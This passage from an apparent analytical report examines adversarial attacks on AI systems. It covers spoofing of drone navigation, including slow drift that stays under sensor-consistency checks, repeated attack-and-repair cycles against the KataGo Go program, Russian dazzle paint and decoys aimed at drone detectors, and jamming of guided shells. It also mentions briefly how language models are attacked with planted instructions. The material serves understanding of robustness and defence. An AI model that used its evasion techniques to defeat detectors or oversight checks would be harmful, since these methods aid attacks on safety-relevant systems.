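|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 2.86 m | 353.5 m | 1 m | 8 m |
| AP-GeM | 50.8 m | 118.0 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| NetVLAD | 103.6 m | 338.6 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| SALAD | 1.80 m | 2.43 m | 1 m | 1 m |

The means are much larger than the medians because a minority of pictures matched places hundreds of metres or even kilometres away. The choice of network mattered as much as the attack, since SALAD was far more accurate on altered pictures than NetVLAD was on untouched ones. The attack still reduced the share of SALAD's matches within 3 metres of the true position from 84.8% to 67.9%, but most of the new errors must have been small.

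Malone and colleagues' attack was stronger than an opponent could easily manage. They altered the images digitally, using the car's true position to compute the changes. Li and Shang also altered images digitally and assumed white-box access. Neither experiment shows that paint or objects on the ground could produce the same errors.

Malone and colleagues also simulated a warning system that let the robot ignore suspicious pictures. When the system caught 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 25% of genuine pictures, it roughly halved the mean error but barely changed the largest errors. They chose these rates for the simulation, so the result shows how good a detector would need to be but doesn't show that one exists.

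### Checking one sensor against another

A drone can also reject a bad position without recognising the attack, by comparing it with what its other sensors predict. Suppose the inertial sensors predict a position with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the camera reports one 60 metres away. The gap is

60 / 10 = 6 standard deviations,

so a rule that rejects anything beyond five discards the camera position. A more careful version also counts the camera's own error. With a standard deviation of 5 metres for the camera, the gap should have one of √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 metres. Sixty metres is then 5.4 standard deviations, and the rule still rejects it. This check would catch most of the huge jumps in the Oxford test.

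Rejection works only for a limited time. The inertial prediction becomes less certain without correction, so the permitted gap between prediction and measurement widens. Once the prediction's standard deviation passes about 11 metres, the same 60-metre error is within the limit. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explains that PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, treats a long run of rejections as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor.

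If the error in the reported position instead grows by only 5 metres at each step, the first false position is 5 metres from the prediction, less than half a standard deviation, so the drone accepts it. The drone gives that position a weight of 0.8, so its estimate moves 4 metres in the wrong direction, and the next prediction starts from there. The following figures are for an inertial prediction with the same 10-metre uncertainty at every step and no random errors.

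| Step | False drift so far | Gap from the prediction | Error in the drone's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 6.0 m | 8.8 m |
| 3 | 15 m | 6.2 m | 13.8 m |
| 12 | 60 m | About 6.3 m | About 59 m |
| 100 | 500 m | About 6.3 m | About 499 m |

By step 12, the reported position is as wrong as the one the rule rejected, but the gap between the reported and predicted positions has levelled off at just over 6 metres. This is because the check compares each new position with a prediction that earlier false positions have already shifted.

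*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates a drone with a standard statistical check that a sensor fails 5% of the time even when it is not under attack. At ten readings a second, that means a false alarm every two seconds on average. A stricter limit would cause too many false alarms.

Averaging the gaps over many steps works better because ordinary errors tend to cancel, while the false drift always points the same way. In this example, the average gap would reach three standard deviations after about 29 steps, when the false drift is 145 metres. Halving the drift to 2.5 metres per step would let an attacker reach about 290 metres before the same test caught it. Ordinary errors do not cancel when a steady wind or a compass that is 30 degrees off pushes the gap in one direction, as the ocean current did for the yacht.

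Satellite spoofing is a more realistic way to make a drone drift slowly off course than altering the scenery. A spoofer can choose any false path, but an opponent who paints the ground would have to make every image along the route match a place slightly farther off. Look-alike terrain is more likely to cause sudden jumps in the estimated position, so some visual systems can withhold a position when the match is ambiguous. *SASGeo* (2026) proposes this feature and tests it on synthetic data. The drone then relies on its inertial sensors until it reaches ground it can recognise. Over a long stretch of snow, the sensors' error may grow too large for the drone to work out its position again.

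## Repeated attack and defence: experiments with Go programs

In most experiments on detectors and navigation, researchers attack a system and measure the damage, but don't then repair the system, attack it again and measure the resources each side used. The longest measured sequence of repeated attacks and repairs comes from the board game Go. Researchers have been attacking a program called KataGo since 2022, while its developer and others have tried to repair it.

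In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point beside it. Broadly, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, which the program uses to search possible continuations before it moves. The user chooses the number of search steps per move, from one to millions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 steps.

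They also argue that Go programs ought to be unusually easy to defend. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, whereas an army can repaint a truck however it likes. Go programs already train against an opponent that is trying to win. Resisting attacks also need not make a program worse at ordinary play, though it often makes image recognition less accurate on ordinary images.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

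Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. It started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position and get the output but could not read the parameters, which amounts to black-box access with unlimited queries.

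The first attacker lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then wrote a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the version with this rule, and it found a different weakness. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move. When KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It lost to human amateurs, however, so it had not become good at Go.

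The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, as almost any amateur would. It doesn't, and it typically rates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

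David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested, though nobody has confirmed it, that the network had learned to estimate a group's safety from local patterns, which works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings.

Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had used either trick. Ordinary opponents rarely build such rings, so years of heavy use provided little evidence about this flaw.

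### Copying the trick by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

For comparison, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start. He had spent months studying the program, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He says in International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) that beating an AI in an even game is currently impossible. He and Pelrine faced different versions of KataGo, but the gap between their results still illustrates how much more effective an exploit can be than skill.

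The attacking program did poorly against Go programs it had never played. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it planned its moves by predicting what KataGo would do. People have done much better, using encirclement without computer help to beat both programs and FineArt, whose software is not public.

A low transfer rate can therefore hide a shared weakness. If an army tested an enemy's printed pattern on a second type of detector and saw little effect, it still would not know whether an opponent could defeat that detector with a variation on the same idea.

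### Repairs to the official version

In December 2022 Wu began adversarial training, starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions in which an encircling attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as people playing online found more variants of the attack. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 search steps.

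Researchers then retrained the attacker against the repaired versions. In the table, a chip-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 graphics chip.

| Version of KataGo | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 steps | Extra training for that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | 97% | 2,223 chip-days |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 chip-days |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 chip-days |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 chip-days |

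Each attacker after the first started from an earlier one, so it didn't have to learn the basic trick again. The last attacker would have needed about three days of extra training on 100 chips.

In their summary of this defence, Tseng and colleagues say that retraining raised the old attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The 92% presumably refers to a lower search setting, because their best listed result at 4,096 steps against a repaired official version is 75%.

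They also found a separate flaw in the December 2023 version. An attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then forbade the recapture it needed. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 steps. Wu found that older versions misjudged such positions too, so his first repair probably didn't create the flaw.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest encircling attack to KataGo's training. Against the version released that May, the encircling attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games. KataGo was therefore effectively defended against these two known attacks within about three months. The added training did not prevent the next encircling attack, shown in the table's last row.

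### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. They trained KataGo against the current attacker, retrained the attacker against the repaired KataGo, and went through this cycle nine times. In each repair, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

The repairs worked against the attacks they were meant for. KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 steps. With enough search, it also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds.

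But the ninth version still lost to new attackers. The researchers trained one of them from an early stage of the original attacker, before it had learned encirclement, and showed it none of the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still learned a form of encirclement and won 81% of games at 512 steps. Its training used less than 5% of the compute used for the repaired version. After about 500 chip-days, it was winning over 60% of games at 256 steps. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo.

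All nine attackers trained in the cycle used encirclement too. They differed mainly in the size, shape and position of the stones inside the ring, and a person who can beat one would almost certainly beat them all. KataGo had apparently learned to counter the particular rings in its training games, but not encirclement in general.

The repairs also weakened KataGo in ordinary games, where the original beat the version from the ninth round 66% of the time at equal search.

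More search helped the defender in every comparison, though by very different amounts.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original | 97% at 4,096 steps | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 | Retrained, encircling | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Retrained, encircling | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
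| After nine rounds | From the ninth round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New, leaves its own stones open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | New, passes its first few turns | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The attackers in the last two rows would win very few games against a program that searched eight times as much. For a drone, the nearest equivalent to more search is probably examining more frames before it commits to a target, but nobody has shown that this would help as much.

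These experiments also show how a defender can become overconfident. The attackers trained in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly against the versions they were meant to beat. A developer who had stopped there might have thought the repair had worked, but the attacker from the ninth round went on to beat all of those versions, even at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

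### What each side spent

Figures like 5% and 8% are so low because they give the attacker's training compute as a share of all the compute that went into the defended program, not just the part used to defend it. For the version after nine rounds, the total was 28,296 chip-days. KataGo's ordinary training, before anyone tried to defend it, took 21,681 of these, and training the attackers it practised against took about 6,330. The nine repairs took only 282.

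The new attacker that won 81% of games took 1,401 chip-days to train, five times as much computing as all nine repairs. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo.

The relevant comparison depends on who finds the attack. Developers who want to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it must search for the attack as well as make the repair. If they wait for the enemy to reveal the attack, they avoid the search but lose drones until the repair is ready.

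These figures can go into the earlier timing model, in which the share of time exposed is *D* / (*A* + *D*). The average repair took 31 chip-days and the average attack 568, so if both sides had the same number of chips, the defender would be exposed for

31 / (568 + 31) ≈ 5%

of the time. This is probably too optimistic. One of the new attackers needed only 211 chip-days of extra training to win 91% of games at 512 steps, which would raise the share to 13%. And *D* here covers only the computing. With 100 chips, a 31-chip-day repair takes less than eight hours, which is probably a small part of an army's adaptation time.

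An attacker's work also stays useful because new attacks usually beat older versions of KataGo too. At 65,536 steps, the attacker trained against the May 2024 version won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained on that older version won only 27%. There were exceptions. For example, the original encircling attacker could not reliably beat a very early version.

This weakens the earlier argument that slow installation gives a force useful variety. If the next countermeasure works on both the old and new software, a mixture of the two provides no protection against it.

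### A different kind of network

KataGo's standard network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. If that causes the weakness, a network that can relate distant points directly, such as a vision transformer, might not have it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained one to play Go, using only games it played against itself. By their estimate, it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 search steps.

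The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps. After about 400 chip-days of retraining, it won 78% of games at 65,536 steps. Other researchers combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable.

So programs with different designs, trained on different games, can have the same flaw. This weakens the case for an army to protect itself by buying two kinds of detector. But both Go programs learned by playing copies of themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused the shared flaw. A copy makes the same mistakes as the original, so it rarely tries anything that would expose them. Detectors can likewise share flaws that come from similar training pictures, so an army might gain more by varying the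 pictures as well.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Little has been published about KataGo itself since 2024. An April 2025 note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes neural networks for Go as still relatively weak with very large groups and capturing races, but does not mention rings. In August 2026 KataGo released a network based on transformers. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the new network misreads complicated fights less often. No published test seems to show whether encirclement still works against it. The 2024 experiment is a reason to doubt that it resists the attack, although the transformer tested then was much weaker.

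Image recognition went through similar cycles earlier, as *Position* (2025) recounts. Adversarial training stopped attacks that altered a picture in a single step, so researchers developed attacks with several steps. Others developed a different defence against these, which later attacks also broke.

The best recent result for defenders concerns language models, the software behind chatbots. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking program and a language model trained against each other. The model's resistance to instructions planted by an attacker rose fairly steadily, even on tests that were not part of the training. KataGo failed a harder kind of test, in which the attacker trains against the finished version. Some of the attackers in *GPT-Red* also settled on a narrow range of methods, as the Go attackers did with rings, and a defender that practises only against those may not be ready for others.

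Defences have done less well in experiments on robots. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), automated agents took turns revising attacks and defences for a simulated humanoid robot. When the robot had no defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped it from reaching its goal. The robot reached its goal in only 11 of the 90 runs that paired those 30 attacks with defences. Some later attacks stayed just below the limits that the defences checked, much as the slow drift did on the yacht.

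The robot reached its goal in only 14 of the 30 defended runs with the ten attacks that had done no harm on their own. The defences may therefore have caused some of these failures, although all eight runs with a defence and no attack succeeded.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a study of attacks on language models that use other software, explains that retraining a defence on known attacks has limits because the attacker moves last and can adapt to whatever the defender has installed. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where the system could get the information it acts on instead of trying to recognise malicious text. KataGo's hand-written rule about passing was a restriction of this type and the only repair that ended a whole kind of attack. A rule against a drone striking outside a set area would limit the harm from a decoy, but no such rule can make a detector find a hidden tank.

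Finding weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations a game-playing program handles badly. It doesn't require training an attacker first. Nobody has shown that MADRID works on KataGo. If it did, it could help the defender more than the attacker, because training attackers was the largest use of computation in the nine-round experiment.

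### How far the comparison with war holds

The attackers in these experiments had far more practice than an enemy could get from watching drones in combat. KataGo-style training uses about 250,000 recorded positions for every million training steps. At that rate, the original attacker's 545 million steps required about 136 million positions. If each game supplied 100 to 300 positions, the attacker played between 450,000 and 1.4 million games. An enemy who saw 50 autonomous drones a day, in line with the dozens that Ukraine reported in one sector, would need about 25 years to see 450,000 of them.

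An opponent with working software from a captured drone could run as many tests as the Go attackers did, and could also read the parameters. The results would still have to transfer to the physical world, which was not necessary in Go. The patches in the California desert failed at this step.

An opponent who already knows how an attack works needs far fewer trials to carry it out. Pelrine learned the encircling attack from game records, and people playing online found variants that Wu then had to add to KataGo's training. An enemy who knows in general what confuses a detector may be as dangerous to an army as one who has stolen a copy of it.

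The military defender also has less information than Wu, who received records of every move in the attacks. A drone with no radio link is usually destroyed along with its images, and video from a second drone shows where the first one hit but not what its camera recorded.

The KataGo repairs needed few examples because the program can play any number of games to the end from one hand-written position, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Developers can't generate new labelled examples this way from a photograph of a painted tank. They can rotate and recolour the photograph, but they need a simulator or more photographs to know how the paint looks in rain or from the other side.

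Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, in which case detectors could be easier to defend than KataGo. Armies can also tolerate more failures than Go researchers can. Losing 42% of games to a very weak player is an embarrassing flaw in a Go program, but a cheap drone that misses 42% of the time may still be worth launching. A commander would probably welcome a repair that lowers a countermeasure's success from 90% to 40%, even though it would count as a failure by the standards of the Go research.

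## War reports on disguising targets from image recognition

The researchers who attacked KataGo could count how often each attack won, but public evidence about disguises in Ukraine consists mostly of photographs bloggers post online and short statements from officials, who have good reasons to withhold details. A photograph can show that an army tried a disguise, but finding out whether it worked would require comparing how often attacks succeeded with and without it.

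### Stripes on Russian supply trucks

In spring 2026 Ukraine stepped up its "middle strikes", drone attacks on Russian supply routes and depots up to 200 km behind the front. Many used the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone with a wingspan of about two metres and a reported price of $4,600 to $6,000. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage published on 13 April of a Hornet-type drone with automated targeting hitting Russian military trucks. A video that Ukraine's Azov Brigade shared three days later shows a red square marking the drone's potential target, according to a France 24 report carried in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Strikes at this range quadrupled between February and May, and the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 of them on Russian logistics vehicles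 in May alone, according to The Telegraph, as relayed in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*.

Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, used press reports and Russian studies of wreckage to work out how the drone operates. It usually flies low along a road while its software identifies objects by type for the operator. The operator picks a target, and the drone locks on from about 300 to 500 metres away, then steers itself into the dive.

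Khomenko recounts in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that on 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a Russian KamAZ truck painted in black and white stripes. The next day a Russian military blogger posted a photograph of a striped KamAZ and called the paint an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a news report published the same day by the Russian site www1.ru, said that the paint was aimed at the Hornet's cameras and that nobody had yet reported how well it worked.

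By 1 June, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had described two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks. One had roughly straight stripes and the other had swirling, leaf-like shapes, and both covered even the wheels. The broadcaster RFE/RL suggested that the second pattern might be an early sign of Russia changing its paint as Ukrainian detectors learned to recognise it. This is unlikely, because Newdick described both patterns only two days after the first report of stripes. Different units were probably trying different designs at the same time. The dates of posts also don't show when the trucks were painted.

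These reports don't suggest that anyone used the Hornet's detector to compute the stripe pattern. Russian forces had captured and dismantled a Hornet but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The painters therefore probably guessed at the pattern.

Ukraine first responded publicly within days, when a spokesperson for Brave1, a government body that promotes new military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but would not discuss specifics. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) cited the interview on 4 June. In July, a Brave1 spokesperson said that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones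 asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist. By then some Russian drones also had dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to recognise.

"Adapting" might mean retraining a detector or telling operators to look out for stripes. Neither statement gives the date of a repair, so the adaptation time can't be calculated from them. The starting date is also unknown, because there is no public evidence that stripes ever protected a truck.

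### Why experts disagree about the paint

Todd Humphreys, whose University of Texas laboratory ran the spoofing tests on the helicopter and the yacht, told RFE/RL that the painted trucks no longer look like the detector's training images. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrain the detector on thousands of images of it. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from the drone's database "would certainly have an effect" on its detector. The laboratory experiments on patches and decals make it plausible that paint has some effect, but their results differed greatly between models. A detector that relies mainly on a truck's outline might lose little accuracy.

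Defense Express objects that a person will still recognise the striped truck, and expects the paint to have little effect on a Ukrainian operator, except perhaps a psychological one. In ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), a Slovak report from early June, Ukrainian drone operators also call the stripes a visual trick with no real influence on the fighting.

The two sides may both be right, because they are talking about different steps of the attack. Let *q* be the chance that the software flags a truck, and *h* the chance that the operator notices one the software has missed. The chance that at least one of them spots the truck is

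*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

Suppose that stripes halve *q* from 0.8 to 0.4. An operator who watches one drone's video closely might have an *h* of 0.9, so the chance of spotting the truck would fall only from 98% to 94%. An operator who has several drones in the air and mostly waits for prompts might have an *h* of 0.1, so the chance would fall from 82% to 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the paint's value depends heavily on how closely a person is watching. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's targeting could allow one operator to oversee several drones, so the paint could become more useful as each crew handles more drones.

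Newdick also thinks the paint is probably meant to prevent detection during the search rather than disrupt the final dive. Once the operator has picked a truck, the tracker takes over, and bold stripes may make the truck easier to follow.

The operators' dismissal is weaker evidence than it seems, because they don't know about any striped trucks that both they and the software missed. They also have an interest in making the enemy's idea look silly. A Russian blogger who posted about the paint had the opposite interest, yet he too thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana. He added that only combat experience would show whether it worked.

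Another objection is that paint that changes only a truck's visible colours should make little difference to thermal cameras, which detect heat. This matters less for the Hornet than for drones that carry such cameras. According to the Russian wreckage studies that Shumlianskyi used, the Hornet has two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one down, and Russian reports of a thermal camera in early spring 2026 described it as experimental. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, told France 24 that some paints may also reduce a vehicle's heat signature, and that crews could combine paint with thermal camouflage.

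Defense Express also argues that the Royal Navy's dazzle paint of 1917 worked on people trying to judge a ship's speed and heading from a distance, and that image recognition doesn't depend on those judgements. This is a good reason not to treat the naval record as evidence that striped trucks will survive, but the stripes could still confuse a detector in some other way.

Newdick points out that striped trucks are far more conspicuous to people than plain green ones, and that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warned France 24 that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

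### How many strikes it would take to find out

Neither army appears to have published hit rates for striped and unstriped trucks. The English-language and Ukrainian press do not seem to have reported any confirmed strike on a striped truck, though Russian-language channels may have posted one.

A single video of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint sometimes fails, and a video of a Hornet missing a striped truck would not show that the paint worked, because Hornets also miss ordinary trucks. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles or the drone could not manoeuvre sharply enough.

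Suppose that 5% of the trucks on the attacked roads had stripes. If the paint had no effect, about six or seven of the 130 strikes Tochnyi counted would be on striped trucks. If it halved a truck's risk, about three would be. But even if the paint did nothing, chance would produce three or fewer about 11% of the time, so even a month of strikes at the May rate would be too little data to settle whether the paint works.

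Analysts would also need to know what share of all trucks are striped, which nobody has published. Units might paint the trucks on the most dangerous roads first, so striped trucks could suffer heavier losses even if the paint helped.

### A military truck dressed as a civilian one

Another Russian disguise is meant to fool people as well as software. Residents of northern Crimea noticed a military Ural-4320 truck with a blue cab and an orange body, according to a Defense Express report relayed by UNIAN. It had extra parts welded on to make it look like a dump truck, and its driver wore civilian clothes. The black number plate was the only sign that it was a military vehicle.

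UNIAN presents this disguise as the Russians' next attempt after the stripes, and claims in its headline that the stripes don't help. Its evidence is a photograph of one truck, which doesn't show why the crew chose the disguise.

Retraining detectors to recognize the disguise would be dangerous. A detector that learned to flag this Ural would probably flag real dump trucks too, and the roads under attack carry both civilian and military traffic. De Cubber similarly says that developers who train a detector on military buses don't want it to label school buses as military. An operator can't easily correct the mistake, because the truck's number plate is hard to see from the air. Defense Express says that the disguise directly violates international humanitarian law and puts civilians at risk. To identify such a truck safely, an army would need information beyond the image, for instance from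 following the truck out of a military depot.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia tried to disguise valuable equipment from image recognition almost three years before the striped trucks appeared. In August 2023 Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers, and a satellite photograph from 28 August shows a Tu-95 at Engels air base covered with them. The analyst Stepanenko dated the tyres to after Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but must have been describing a later or wider use of them.

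Newdick's outlet, TWZ, proposed in 2023 that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with a stored image. It treats a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. In a discussion of AI and data, Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that if someone puts tyres on top of an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" identifying it as a plane.

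Moore presumably knew of tests that the public has not seen, and she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a Russian trick, so her remark supports the claim that tyres can affect image recognition better than a photograph does. But she gave no figures, did not say which models had difficulty or from what distance, and did not mention any weapon that had missed a bomber because of tyres.

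She was also talking about computer vision models in general, while the weapons TWZ discussed compare images, perhaps without any machine learning. Tyres might, for example, defeat a detector trained on uncovered aircraft but not an image-matching system, which could still find the aircraft from the shape of the parking area around it. Newdick writes that Russian warships based in Crimea were given shading in the same period to break up their silhouettes, but he gives no evidence of how it affected attacks.

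### Painted outlines and decoys

A decoy must raise the detector's score for something worthless above the detection threshold, whereas the stripes lower the score of a real target. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, but cites no case of a missile hitting one.

A flat outline of an aircraft is most convincing from directly above. It has no height and casts no shadow, so it should look less and less like an aircraft to a camera approaching at a low angle. It could still fool a planner who chose the target from an overhead photograph, but the weapon's software would not have caused that error.

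Physical decoys such as dummy vehicles are harder to reject because they have height and shadows. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI systems can mistake decoys for real targets less often by checking an object's geometry, surface texture and heat. The ministry is describing its own weapons during a campaign, and no independent test of the claim seems to be public. The heat check needs a thermal camera, which most Hornets apparently lack.

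Even if the claim is true, it doesn't reveal how many drones the decoys would waste. Suppose that a system accepts 90% of real trucks and only 20% of decoys, and attacks everything it accepts. With equal numbers of trucks and decoys on the ground, the share of its attacks that go to decoys is

0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 18%.

With three decoys for every truck, the share of accepted targets that are decoys rises to 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 40%, although the software is as good as before. An independent test would therefore have to measure the acceptance rates for both trucks and decoys, using decoys the developers had never seen. Commanders would still have to estimate how many decoys the enemy had put out.

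### From combat video to a retrained detector

Developers need pictures of striped trucks before they can fix a detector that misses them. The Hornet can send its video back by radio or through a Starlink terminal, so the operator can save the pictures even though the drone destroys itself.

People then have to find the striped trucks in the recordings themselves, because a detector that failed to flag a truck during the flight would probably miss it again when run on the video. They have to look through the footage, or at least the footage of attacks that went wrong.

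The defence ministry's Avengers team wrote the common rules for the next step, labelling. The ministry then passes data to drone developers through two platforms, Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine expands use of AI for counter-UAS and aerial threat detection*. The datasets come from the battlefield and cover Russian attack and reconnaissance drones and other military equipment.

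Public reports don't establish how often developers retrain recognition models, who checks the new versions, or how those versions reach drones already with front-line units. The earlier timing model showed that slow installation could matter as much as slow retraining.

The number of developers complicates this further. By the ministry's count, more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and the armed forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision. Many developers would therefore each have to update their own systems using the new pictures of striped trucks. For a time, a unit that flies drones from several makers might have some that recognise the striped trucks and some that don't.

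Retraining may be faster than Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images suggests. A minute of video at 25 frames a second contains 1,500 frames, although most look nearly the same and add little to the detector's training. Newdick notes that developers can also train detectors quickly in a digital environment. They could put stripes on a computer model of a truck and produce pictures of it from any height and in any light. They could also prepare for patterns that Russia has not used yet, but Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to cover an endless supply of them. He cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on one disguise and gain very little once the next appeared.

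If developers rely on combat video alone, a rare disguise may keep working longer than a common one. The Economist's article predicts that striped trucks will appear in training data once there are enough of them. A few striped trucks might go unnoticed by developers for months, but the paint would protect only those few.

The Hornet may not depend on the Ukrainian platforms, because an American company, Perennial Autonomy, makes it. Russian sources cited by Shumlianskyi say the company quickly incorporates combat experience into the drone's design. They are describing the whole aircraft and give no evidence that the company has retrained the detector on striped trucks.

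## War reports on jamming, guided weapons and interceptors

Jamming is better documented than striped trucks, for which nobody has published the date of a fix, because Ukraine's army counted how often its guided shells and bombs hit before and after Russia learned to disrupt them. Nearly all of these weapons use conventional guidance, so the counts show how fast an opponent reacts and how long a fix takes to arrive, but not how long developers need to retrain a detector.

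Many figures from the war give a weapon's working life, from its first use until a countermeasure defeats it. Adaptation time starts only then. A radio that lasts three months before the enemy learns to jam it might then take a week or a year to fix.

### Excalibur and the six-week claim

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates its crew enters before firing. Its conventional software tracks its flight with inertial sensors and uses GPS to correct their errors. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, reported that one version was 97% reliable in an American test in early 2014. That figure does not show how often the shell would hit its target under Russian jamming.

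The best-known claim about Excalibur in Ukraine is that Russia defeated it in six weeks. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to the US Congress, Patt (2024) stated that the shell's hit rate fell from 70% to 6% after six weeks. Patt, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, was arguing that the Pentagon should update its software faster. According to AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery*, a US Army official repeated the six-week figure to reporters while making the same argument. But at the hearing, Patt said the fall took "a few months", according to Defense One (2024).

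Patt credits Jack Watling of RUSI in a footnote. Watling and Noah Sylvia later wrote *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* for RUSI, and The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted its opening. The opening gives the same figures of 70% and 6%, but it dates the low point to August 2023 and does not mention six weeks. It also attributes most of the early misses to soldiers reporting the wrong coordinates.

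The other source is a confidential Ukrainian study. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, and fewer than 10% did several months later. According to a later New York Times article, relayed by Kyiv Post, the study covered nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. A second confidential report reached the same conclusion, but according to The Japan Times (2024), which carried the New York Times article, the reporter saw only one of the two reports and heard the other described.

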